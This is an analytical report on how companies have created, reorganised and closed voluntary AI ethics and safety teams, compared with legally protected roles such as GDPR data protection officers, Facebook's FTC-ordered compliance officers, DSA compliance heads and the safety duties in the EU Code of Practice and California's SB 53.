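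The following month, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A year later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that the company would not give any figures. Alex Hanna, who had left the team in February 2022, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said her teams were still growing.

The new division had no power over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who worked there, told Tech Brew that divisions such as Search and Ads did not have to get an ethics review, so its staff had to persuade them that ethics would make their products better. He said the teams that did ask for reviews, such as YouTube's, were the ones that heard from customers when something went wrong.

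A separate Google team, Responsible Innovation, checked projects against the company's AI principles. OODA Loop reports that the team did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that in early 2024 the team's founder left their role and Google moved 90% of the team to its trust and safety department. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

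That April, Google also moved the Responsible AI teams in its research arm to Google DeepMind, its main AI developer. Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the move would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", and that the company was investing more in testing AI systems. Google has therefore kept paying for this work since 2020, but the people doing it have had new managers every few years.

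### Microsoft and Meta moved the work into product teams

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, and a separate Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply them. A former member of the Ethics and Society team said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that designers would read the principles and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game that helped designers imagine how a product might hurt someone.

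Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and transferred most of the others. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, attributed the cut to heavy pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would. He also told the team that it was not going away but "evolving", as more of its work moved into the product teams.

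Microsoft closed its ethics and society team on 6 March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI.

The team's influence was uncertain even before the closure. In 2022 it warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text, could imitate an artist's style if a user typed little more than the artist's name. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in several test countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could have made other changes.

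The Office of Responsible AI survived, and Microsoft said in 2023 that it had increased the office's "scale and scope", according to 80 Level. The office may have survived because it writes principles for the whole company and so seldom holds up a particular launch. Alternatively, Microsoft may have had several groups doing related work and closed one to save money. Platformer counted three such groups remaining after the closure.

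Meta gave a similar explanation when it closed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, saying it wanted the staff closer to "core product development", according to Computing. A spokesperson said that most joined the generative AI division, which Meta had created that February to develop products, and that others went to AI infrastructure (Newsio, *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team*, 2023). Meta had already laid off some of the team's members earlier that year (TechTarget, *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*).

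IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reports that Meta promised the team's former members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. They may have done so, but nobody outside the company can check a promise like this, because a disbanded team has no head to question and no budget to compare with last year's.

### OpenAI closed three teams in two years

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Its task was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

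The team never got anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity. One said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The GDPR's promise of the resources a data protection officer needs is not much more precise, but an officer who doesn't get them can complain to a regulator.

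The team also depended heavily on its co-leader Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. As a board member, he voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power then got worse, while another said it had been just as bad from the start. The sources agreed that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough standing in the company to argue for its share.

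Sutskever formally left in May 2024. The other leader, Jan Leike, resigned two days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and reassigning them. It said it was integrating their work more deeply into its research teams, a change that Axios reported had begun weeks earlier. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work. They put more weight on testing the models under development than on theories about future ones.

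OpenAI made another co-founder, John Schulman, the scientific lead for this work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. By late August he had left too, along with several other safety researchers named by Fortune (2024). Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, so some of the expertise OpenAI lost went to a rival developer's voluntary safety work.

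OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed more amicably. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks.) Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, saying he had done what he set out to do and would have more impact and less bias outside the company. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. Quartz reported that the team's economists moved to the new chief economist and the rest to other teams. Still, a company that considered the function necessary would have looked for a new head, as a bank must when its chief risk officer leaves.

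Some of Brundage's projects were due to go to Mission Alignment, according to Beecom. OpenAI had created this team a month earlier to explain the company's mission to its employees and the public. It was not mainly a safety team, but Data Phoenix describes part of its task as ensuring that the company's internal operations fitted the mission, which is a kind of checking. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI closed the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

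### Did OpenAI also close its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team resembles a bank's risk department more than the other three teams do, because it assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning, though it told CNBC that he would still work on safety. The next head left the team in 2025, and OpenAI spread the work across several groups. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was advertising for another head in December 2025.

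*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. This would be like putting a bank's risk department under its head of lending, unless the new vice president cares as much about safety as about research results. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left after less than a year, according to *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026).

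In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in July and moved the team's senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The news site The Next Web then updated its article, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), to treat the closure as disputed.

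The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. If three groups of specialists sit in different places and report to one person, the company can call them a team and a newspaper can call them dispersed. Because the function is voluntary, there is no official answer as to which description is right. With a German company's DPO, it is clear whether someone holds the post, and the regulator has the DPO's contact details.

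### How typical are these cases?

Nobody has a full list of voluntary AI ethics and safety teams, so nobody can say what share of them companies have closed. Regulators across Europe can count data protection officers because organisations have to register them. Information about voluntary teams comes mostly from journalists, who are much more likely to write about a team when it closes than when it carries on as usual.

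Some voluntary functions have lasted or grown. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and the staff whom Google moved to DeepMind are two examples. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its four-month-old Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee. Anthropic still employs safety researchers and created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer under its own safety policy. However, most of what outsiders know about these functions comes from the companies, which have an interest in making them sound strong.

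It is also hard to separate hostility to ethics work from ordinary cost-cutting. Twitter cut its AI ethics staff in 2022 while laying off about half of the company. Microsoft laid off 10,000 people, fewer than one in twenty of its employees, but they included everyone left in Ethics and Society. A company that wants to save money on a unit of seven people will often close the whole unit, so this may not reflect hostility. The October recording is stronger evidence, because in it Montgomery gave speed as the reason for breaking up the team, three months before Microsoft announced the layoffs.

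Only some of these teams did the job of a protected officer. OpenAI's Superalignment team and Google's Ethical AI team mainly did research, and a law requiring a safety officer would not have obliged either company to keep its researchers. Ethics and Society, Responsible Innovation, Preparedness and perhaps Meta's team are closer comparisons, because they examined what their company was about to release or helped others examine it.

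### Who takes the risk of objecting?

Press reports contain little about daily work in teams that never made the news. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without specialising in ethics. The researchers, one of whom worked at Google, also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

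The researchers had contacted more than 150 people. Many declined to be interviewed, often because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. The sample may therefore leave out the most frightened employees and contented ones who saw no reason to talk.

Most interviewees described their colleagues as friendly. Engineers said they wanted to help, but they had a launch date, and their bosses judged them on measures such as revenue or monthly users. Ethics staff often arrived after the model was trained, when changing it would delay the product. They had no authority to insist on changes, so they made allies and learned the product team's jargon. One woman very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help people make a better product.

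Ethics staff relied on relationships they had built, which frequent reorganisations could break up. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. A reorganisation can therefore weaken a team that keeps all its members and budget, and this would not show up in a count of closures.

Ali and colleagues conclude that the risk of objecting falls on individuals. The company announces principles, but an employee has to decide whether to tell a product team to stop, and her promotion may depend on people who want to launch. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work, and many mentioned what had happened to Gebru.

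A man the researchers call Dave started his company's AI ethics work. He realised that if a serious problem appeared shortly before a launch, he would be the one to find it and might have to become a whistleblower. There were "really no protections in place for me", he said, and he left. A rule against penalising him might have kept him there.

Such a rule would have done less for most of the others, whose usual difficulty was that colleagues were friendly but too busy. They wanted the company to require ethics reviews early in a project and to let ethics staff order changes before a launch. The GDPR gives data protection officers a right to early involvement, which many organisations ignore, but no power to order changes. Some banks give their chief risk officer a veto over loans, which is closer to what the ethics staff wanted.

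## How have legally required officers fared at large technology companies?

A few large technology companies have had legally required officers and voluntary ethics teams at the same time. These companies are the closest available test of what a legal mandate does, because both functions had the same owner and the same money troubles. Twitter kept its required post through a mass layoff but not its voluntary team. It is much harder to tell whether required officers changed any decisions, even at X (Twitter's name since 2023), where auditors examined the question.

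### Twitter loses its data protection officer

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in late October 2022 and soon dismissed around 3,700 people, according to the Irish Examiner's *Twitter turmoil sparks 'close’ privacy scrutiny in EU*. The layoffs included the company's AI ethics team. No law required Twitter to have such a team, so the company did not have to replace it or tell a regulator it was gone.

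On 9 November 2022, Twitter's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, resigned along with the heads of information security and compliance, according to IAPP's *Twitter's top privacy, security personnel resign amid company changes* (2022). HR Policy Global reported that Kieran was also the company's data protection officer (DPO), the only one it had ever had.

The GDPR required Twitter to have a DPO, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervised the company because its European base was in Dublin. On 11 November 2022, the regulator asked for a meeting. The Irish Times' *Twitter meets Irish data protection watchdog* (2022) quotes the regulator's concern about "the departure of senior staff, including the data protection officer". They met on 14 November. The Irish Times' *Twitter to continue processing EU users' data in Dublin* (2022) reports that by the next day, Twitter had named Renato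 Monteiro, its director of international privacy and data protection, as acting DPO and given the regulator his contact details.

The Irish regulator also asked whether Twitter would still make its decisions about EU users' data in Dublin, and Twitter said that this would not change. Under the GDPR, a company that makes these decisions in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. If Twitter had moved them to California, it could have faced separate proceedings in every EU country. Twitter therefore had a reason, largely unrelated to the DPO, to satisfy the Irish regulator.

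Naming an acting DPO also cost Twitter little, because it gave the title to someone who already worked there, whereas keeping the ethics team would have meant paying a group of researchers. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that by 28 November the regulator was in almost daily contact with Twitter and considered the DPO question settled, but had begun to worry that the company had too few staff left to comply with the law.

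The comparison is good evidence that a legal requirement helps a function survive, because the same owner cut staff across the same company within weeks, and the legally required function returned almost immediately. But it covers only one company, and few new owners dismiss half the staff in their first weeks.

The Twitter case gives no evidence on job security, because Kieran resigned and the GDPR's ban on dismissing DPOs was never tested. It also doesn't show whether Monteiro had any influence. The DPO role survived, but it could not replace the other function because the two did different work. For example, a DPO has no duty to check whether Twitter's algorithms promote one party's politicians more than another's, unless the problem concerns personal data.

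When Meta closed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, a US order still required it to keep privacy compliance officers.

### How can an order restrain a controlling founder?

Board approval, the usual safeguard for a bank's chief risk officer, offers little protection at a company whose chief executive can replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta (formerly Facebook), holds more than half of the shareholders' votes.

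In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, accused Facebook of breaking a privacy order from 2012. Facebook neither admitted nor denied it, but agreed to pay $5 billion and to obey a new order for 20 years. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) protects the company's privacy compliance officers, one of whom must be the chief privacy officer for product, in four ways:

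- Facebook can remove a compliance officer only if a majority of the board's independent privacy committee votes for it. The committee must also approve her appointment.
- The committee's members must be directors who are neither executives nor employees, and who can understand privacy policies and compliance programmes.
- The board can appoint or remove committee members only on the recommendation of a nominating committee, which also consists of independent directors.
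- Facebook had to amend its corporate charter to limit the removal of directors, and it may not alter the new provision while the order lasts.

Accounts of the charter amendment differ on who can remove committee members. A law firm's note on JD Supra describes removal by shareholders, only for cause and by a vote of two-thirds of the shares, while the FTC's press release mentions a supermajority of the board. The FTC majority's statement, FTC (2019), describes the amendment as protection against the controlling shareholder, which fits better with a shareholder vote. If the threshold is two-thirds, Zuckerberg cannot reach it alone.

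Suppose a compliance officer objects to a feature that suggests new friends by working out who sleeps in the same building, and Zuckerberg wants to replace her. He has to persuade a majority of the privacy committee. If they refuse, he can't appoint friendlier members, because the nominating committee controls who joins. This protection is much stronger than the one in the banking rules.

But he may not need to remove the compliance officer, because the order does not give her a veto. Facebook must review the feature's privacy risks before launch and record whether it approved the feature, approved it with conditions or rejected it, but the order lets Facebook choose who decides.

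The order requires Facebook to record, for any new product with a material privacy risk, each safeguard it knew of but did not adopt, and why. Every quarter the compliance officers send these records to Zuckerberg and an outside assessor, and the FTC can ask for a copy. The GDPR's articles on DPOs contain no such duty. Facebook's records could show how much influence its officers have, but the company does not have to publish them.

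Each quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify to the FTC that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects, and that Facebook knows of no serious breach that it has neither corrected nor disclosed. An officer can refuse to sign, which gives her some leverage. But Zuckerberg may rely on what he already knows, on certificates from his staff and on summaries of the quarterly reports and incident reports, so he can sign honestly without having looked for problems himself.

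The reporting line also has an odd gap, because the order does not guarantee the compliance officers a private meeting with the privacy committee. The committee must meet the outside assessor every quarter without managers in the room, but "management" briefs it on the privacy programme. An officer who disagrees with her superiors may have to tell the committee in front of them, or tell the assessor and hope that he passes it on.

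### Did Facebook comply?

The FTC's majority predicted that the order would probably reveal any breach and lead to a quick remedy. Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter dissented. According to Hunton's *How Facebook's $5 Billion FTC Settlement Is Shaping Compliance Expectations*, they objected that the fine and the remedies were too weak and that no individual was held liable. Chopra wrote that the settlement gave Facebook's officers and directors "a gift of immunity" for failing to ensure that the company obeyed the 2012 order.

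In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the new order either. It said the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that put the public at substantial risk. Meta disputed the allegations. If the FTC is correct, the majority was right that the assessor would find problems but wrong that Meta would fix them quickly.

The FTC then proposed, among other remedies, to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied. The FTC evidently no longer thought that reviews, reports and signatures were enough, and wanted an outsider to have the power to stop a launch. The 2019 order had given that power to neither the assessor nor the compliance officers.

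None of this shows that the officers' protection failed. A protected officer can still run a programme with gaps because she lacks staff, product teams hide things from her, or she is not very good at her job. The public evidence does not show which of these reasons applies.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 41 requires them to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources". Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about risks or breaches of the law. The platform must give the head's name and contact details to the European Commission and the national regulator, and it may not remove the head without the management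 body's prior approval.

Much of Article 41 of the Digital Services Act resembles the EU's rule for heads of risk at banks. But to remove its head of risk, a bank needs the approval of the body that oversees its executives. To remove a head of compliance, Article 41 requires only the approval of the management body, which can include the executives. Article 41 also contains no equivalent of Facebook's charter amendment. In 2024, Musk owned X and could replace its chief executive, Linda Yaccarino.

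The compliance officers' tasks go further than a DPO's. Besides cooperating with regulators, advising managers and monitoring compliance, they must *ensure* that the platform identifies the risks its service creates for society and takes reasonable measures against them, but they have no power to order changes. However, the law requires the management body to spend enough time on these risks, provide adequate resources and review its policies on them at least once a year.

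Compliance officers also organise and supervise the independent audit that each platform must undergo every year. The audit covers Article 41, which governs the compliance function, so the head of compliance helps to arrange an audit of their own department.

### What auditors found at X

X's *Independent Audit* (2024), by FTI Consulting, covers the year to August 2024. FTI divided Article 41 into seven obligations and judged that X complied with all of them, though it added comments on two.

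X set up its compliance function in 2023 and appointed its current compliance officer in March 2024, about seven months after the rules began to apply to it. FTI could see little of what the function had been like before her appointment. The officer reported to the chief executive, which FTI accepted as a direct line to the management body. X showed FTI a charter with the required safeguard on removing her.

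FTI wrote that it had "not been clear" whether the function had enough authority and stature, because the business side had repeatedly responded slowly to its requests. It suggested that the business might still be getting used to the new law. FTI then gave X a fully positive rating on that requirement and made no recommendation on it. In its summary, FTI told X to strengthen the function's ability to influence decisions, but under another part of Article 41 it said it was satisfied "to a high level of assurance" that the function was suitably empowered.

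FTI explained the positive rating partly by citing written policies and partly by citing the compliance staff's openness with the auditors. Their openness is a good sign, but it does not show whether anyone else at X listens to them. Edelman thought American judges made the same mistake about employers' equal-opportunity offices.

FTI had the most trouble assessing whether X's leaders had met their duties. It could not tell whether they took an active part in risk decisions, because X had blacked out parts of the documents it supplied. It also received no evidence about resources. FTI did not find X in breach, because it had seen no proof of a breach, but it recommended that X keep full minutes of its risk reviews.

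X then changed auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that every other platform kept its auditor and that FTI's report had been relatively critical. X may have had other reasons to switch, such as price. Facebook could not have switched assessors so easily, because under its order the privacy committee must vote to remove the assessor and the FTC must approve the replacement.

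The new auditor, the accounting firm BDO, covered August 2024 to June 2025. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no opinion on ten obligations that the European Commission was investigating and reports no breaches of the others. X's formal response to the audit, X (2025), lists the obligations that received lower ratings, and Article 41 is not among them, so BDO seems to have rated it fully positive. The compliance function may have gained authority since 2024, or BDO may have been easier to satisfy.

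### Other platforms

An overall audit result is weak evidence of how a platform's compliance officers have performed, because a single failure makes the whole opinion negative. In the first year, all 19 audited services except Wikipedia received negative conclusions, and in the second year 19 of 21 received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Google complained that its services had failed even though the auditor found they met 331 of 352 obligations.

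KPMG, which audits some platforms itself, lists recurring problems in its *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark*. They involve platforms' terms and conditions, handling of reports about illegal content, and transparency reports, but not their compliance functions. The most likely explanation is that a company can create a compliance department by hiring people and writing a charter, but has to change how it operates to answer millions of complaints on time.

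Auditors may also apply vague rules leniently. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised them for using hollow criteria and avoiding any interpretation of the law. That matters a lot for Article 41, because an auditor who won't decide how much authority is "sufficient" can only check that the department exists. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* likewise found that auditors relied almost entirely on the companies' existing internal processes.

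### The fine against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X misled users with its paid blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. Three months earlier, X had written in its response to BDO's audit that it had controls and processes for every matter under investigation.

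The audits had given little warning of this decision. FTI had found X's controls against deceptive design insufficient, but had rated researchers' access fully positive and the advertising archive largely positive. BDO had given no opinion on any of the three.

A platform can therefore break the law in several ways even when two auditors have approved its compliance function. This doesn't show that the function was useless. Twitter began selling blue checkmarks in 2022, before Article 41 applied to it, so the compliance officer would have had to persuade X to change a product that was already bringing in subscriptions. She may have tried, but Article 41 does not require X to record why it rejects her advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether she warned X and was overruled or never raised the matter.

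In its assessment of the risks of its service, X (2025) lists the "Independent Compliance Function" among the teams that contributed, along with product engineers, lawyers and the board. This is evidence that the function took part, but not that it changed anything.

### Did protection keep the posts filled?

The three sets of rules use the legal tools in different combinations:

| | DPO under the GDPR | Facebook's compliance officers | Head of compliance under the DSA |
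| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | Not for performing her tasks | Only if the independent privacy committee agrees | Only if the management body agrees |
| Instructions | Banned | No express ban | No express ban, but independent of operations |
| Reports to | Highest level of management | Chief executive and outside assessor | Management body |
| Resources | What she needs for her tasks | No express guarantee | "Sufficient" |
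| Conflicting duties | Banned | No express ban | Management body must prevent them |
| Regulator | May consult it on any matter | Certifies compliance to it every quarter | Cooperates with it |
| How long the rule lasts | Until the EU changes the law | 20 years | Until the EU changes the law |

Facebook's officers have the strongest protection against a controlling founder, but they lack several guarantees that a data protection officer has. The Digital Services Act borrows from banking law, and its removal rule is the weakest of the three if the management body sides with the chief executive.

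Companies may have kept the posts filled because they feared regulators, and none of this protection may have mattered. Twitter's case fits that explanation well. Its DPO had resigned, so a rule against dismissal could not have kept the post filled, but the company named an acting DPO within days of the Irish regulator's request. Refusing could have brought a fine of up to roughly $100 million, based on Twitter's 2021 revenue of about $5 billion. According to IAPP, the FTC, which had its own order against Twitter, had also announced that it was watching and was prepared to use its powers.

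Fines alone don't explain the difference between the DPO and the ethics team, however. No law required Twitter to have an ethics team, so no regulator could have fined the company for closing it. The legal duty and the threat of a fine worked together, but it remains uncertain whether protection from removal had any further effect.

Legal protection probably did little to help the post itself survive. Large American banks generally keep a chief risk officer even where the Federal Reserve's rule is the only one that applies. Silicon Valley Bank took about eight months to replace its chief risk officer, while Twitter replaced its data protection officer (DPO) in under a week. An acting DPO is much easier to find than a chief risk officer for a bank in trouble, but the Irish regulator also asked Twitter about the vacancy within two days.

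Protection could still affect who holds the post and how freely that person speaks. To test this, a researcher would need cases in which a company wanted to remove an officer for objecting and the rule either prevented the removal or failed to. German courts have published a few cases about removing DPOs. At Facebook and X, any such dispute would probably have been private. A rule that worked perfectly would leave even less evidence, because the chief executive would not try to remove the officer.

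## What internal safety roles do current AI rules call for?

The European Union's guidance for frontier developers describes a safety executive much like a bank's chief risk officer (CRO), and California bans retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers. But neither requires a company to get board approval or show just cause before replacing its safety executive. The main American commitment on internal safety roles at the federal level is a one-page promise that six companies signed in September 2026.

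### Four responsibilities in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The companies must assess and reduce the risk, but the Act does not require them to appoint anyone to check that they do.

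More detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Commitment 8 of that chapter covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. Its first part, Measure 8.1, divides the work into four responsibilities, and the Code presumes that a company has done enough if it assigns them like this:

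| Responsibility | Who holds it | Closest role in a bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | A committee of the board in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body | Board risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Heads of business units |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function | Head of internal audit |

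A company can organise itself differently, but then it cannot rely on the presumption if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks whether its arrangements are good enough. Smaller companies get simpler options, such as giving the oversight job to one board member instead of a committee.

Suppose a new AI model turns out to be good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. The duties are divided almost exactly as in the three lines model. The head of research is responsible for controlling the risk, even though he also wants to launch the AI model. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, assesses the risk and monitors how he handles it. Internal auditors check whether the whole process works and report to the board committee.

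The strictest part is the ban on conflicting duties, under which the monitoring executive may not be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that could produce the risk. A developer that puts its safety department under its head of research can still comply with the Code, but to qualify for the presumption it would need another executive to do the monitoring.

In other ways the monitoring executive is weaker than a CRO. She belongs to the company's executive leadership, and Commitment 8 makes the auditors, but not her, responsible for reporting to the board's overseers. Her duties also conflict, because she conducts risk assessments and monitors the process they belong to. A data protection officer (DPO) has the same problem when she writes the impact assessments she is supposed to review.

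Measure 8.2 requires the company's leaders to oversee how much staff, money, information and computing power each responsible person gets. The amount only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. The GDPR's list of resources for DPOs does not mention computing power, but a safety team at a frontier developer can do little without it, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and lists seven examples. One is giving the staff who assess risks "sufficient independence" to do so without bias. Another is not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The list ends with "and/or", so a company doesn't have to show every item. The retaliation example would not cover an executive who objects at a meeting and tells nobody outside the company.

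Commitment 8 describes an executive who monitors risk and runs neither research nor products, but it has no rule on removing that executive. A chief executive could dismiss her for delaying a launch and appoint someone more agreeable the next day, and the company would still fit the description.

### How binding is the Code?

The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

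The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can fine a company only for breaking the Act, which does not mention a monitoring executive. If a signatory left the post empty, the AI Office could ask how the company was managing its risks, but the vacancy alone would not break the Act. When Twitter lost its DPO, by contrast, the Irish regulator could cite a law requiring one.

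The AI Office would probably find out if a signatory abolished the post. Each signatory must write a safety framework that describes how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Updates are due within the same period, with an explanation of what changed and why. While it has a model on the market, a signatory must also assess at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, and record any lapses. However, a framework can describe responsibilities by job title, so a signatory that replaced the person in the post but kept the title might have nothing to update.

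These documents are only useful if somebody reads them, and the experts who led the drafting supported calls to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They expected the duties to cover about five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They also thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers had gaps.

### California protects the person who speaks up

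California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for ensuring that it follows its own safety procedures. The law leaves those practices to the company, which could appoint a chief safety officer, set up a committee or give the job to its lawyers.

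However, the law gives some force to whatever the company chooses. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework promises that a safety officer will review every new model, the company can't simply skip the review. It can change the framework, but it must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. This constraint is modest, and a company can avoid it by writing a vague framework in the first place.

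SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, it may not punish them for reporting it. This covers reports inside the company, to the employee's manager or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, as well as reports to the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

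Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give the person who reported monthly updates on their response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This is the closest equivalent in SB 53 to a CRO's reporting line to the board, but the board receives individual complaints rather than regular assessments of the company's risks.

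New York's legislature went further on one point when it passed a version of its RAISE Act in June 2025 that required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The state later revised the Act to bring it closer to California's law, and the revised Act takes effect in January 2027. Naming a senior person gives regulators a contact and makes clear who is responsible, but the 2025 text did not limit the company's power to replace that person.

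### A vice president objects to a launch

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has signed the EU's Code. In its published framework, it promises that before any launch, outside biologists will repeat its tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Two weeks before a new model launches, nobody has hired the biologists. The vice president for safety writes to the chief executive that launching on time would break the framework. The chief executive launches on time. A month later, he merges her department into research to save money and dismisses her.

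Under the Code, the merger matters more than the dismissal. If the head of research now does the monitoring, the company can no longer rely on the presumption, and the AI Office may ask it to explain the new structure. The company could satisfy the AI Office by assigning the monitoring to another executive, but Commitment 8 does not help the vice president get her post back.

SB 53 gives her a better chance. The law covers her memo because the breach of the framework she warned her boss about is also a breach of SB 53. If she shows in court that the memo contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, which is hard to do a month after such a memo. She has more protection than a DPO under the GDPR alone, but less than a DPO in Germany, who would not have to show any link between the memo and the dismissal.

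The GDPR protects a DPO for performing any of her tasks, while SB 53 protects a safety employee only for certain disclosures. SB 53 may not protect a safety officer whose memo says that the company's tests were badly designed and that it should spend another month on them. If the company's biologists repeated the tests as promised, the company has kept its word. She may also be unable to point to a specific and substantial danger, because a badly designed test doesn't show whether there is one. Most of a safety officer's useful objections are probably of this kind.

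SB 53 also protects people but not the posts they hold. If the company had closed the department without a dispute, nobody would have had a claim, and the law would not have required the company to replace it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. The companies promise four layers of checks:

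- controls that monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find

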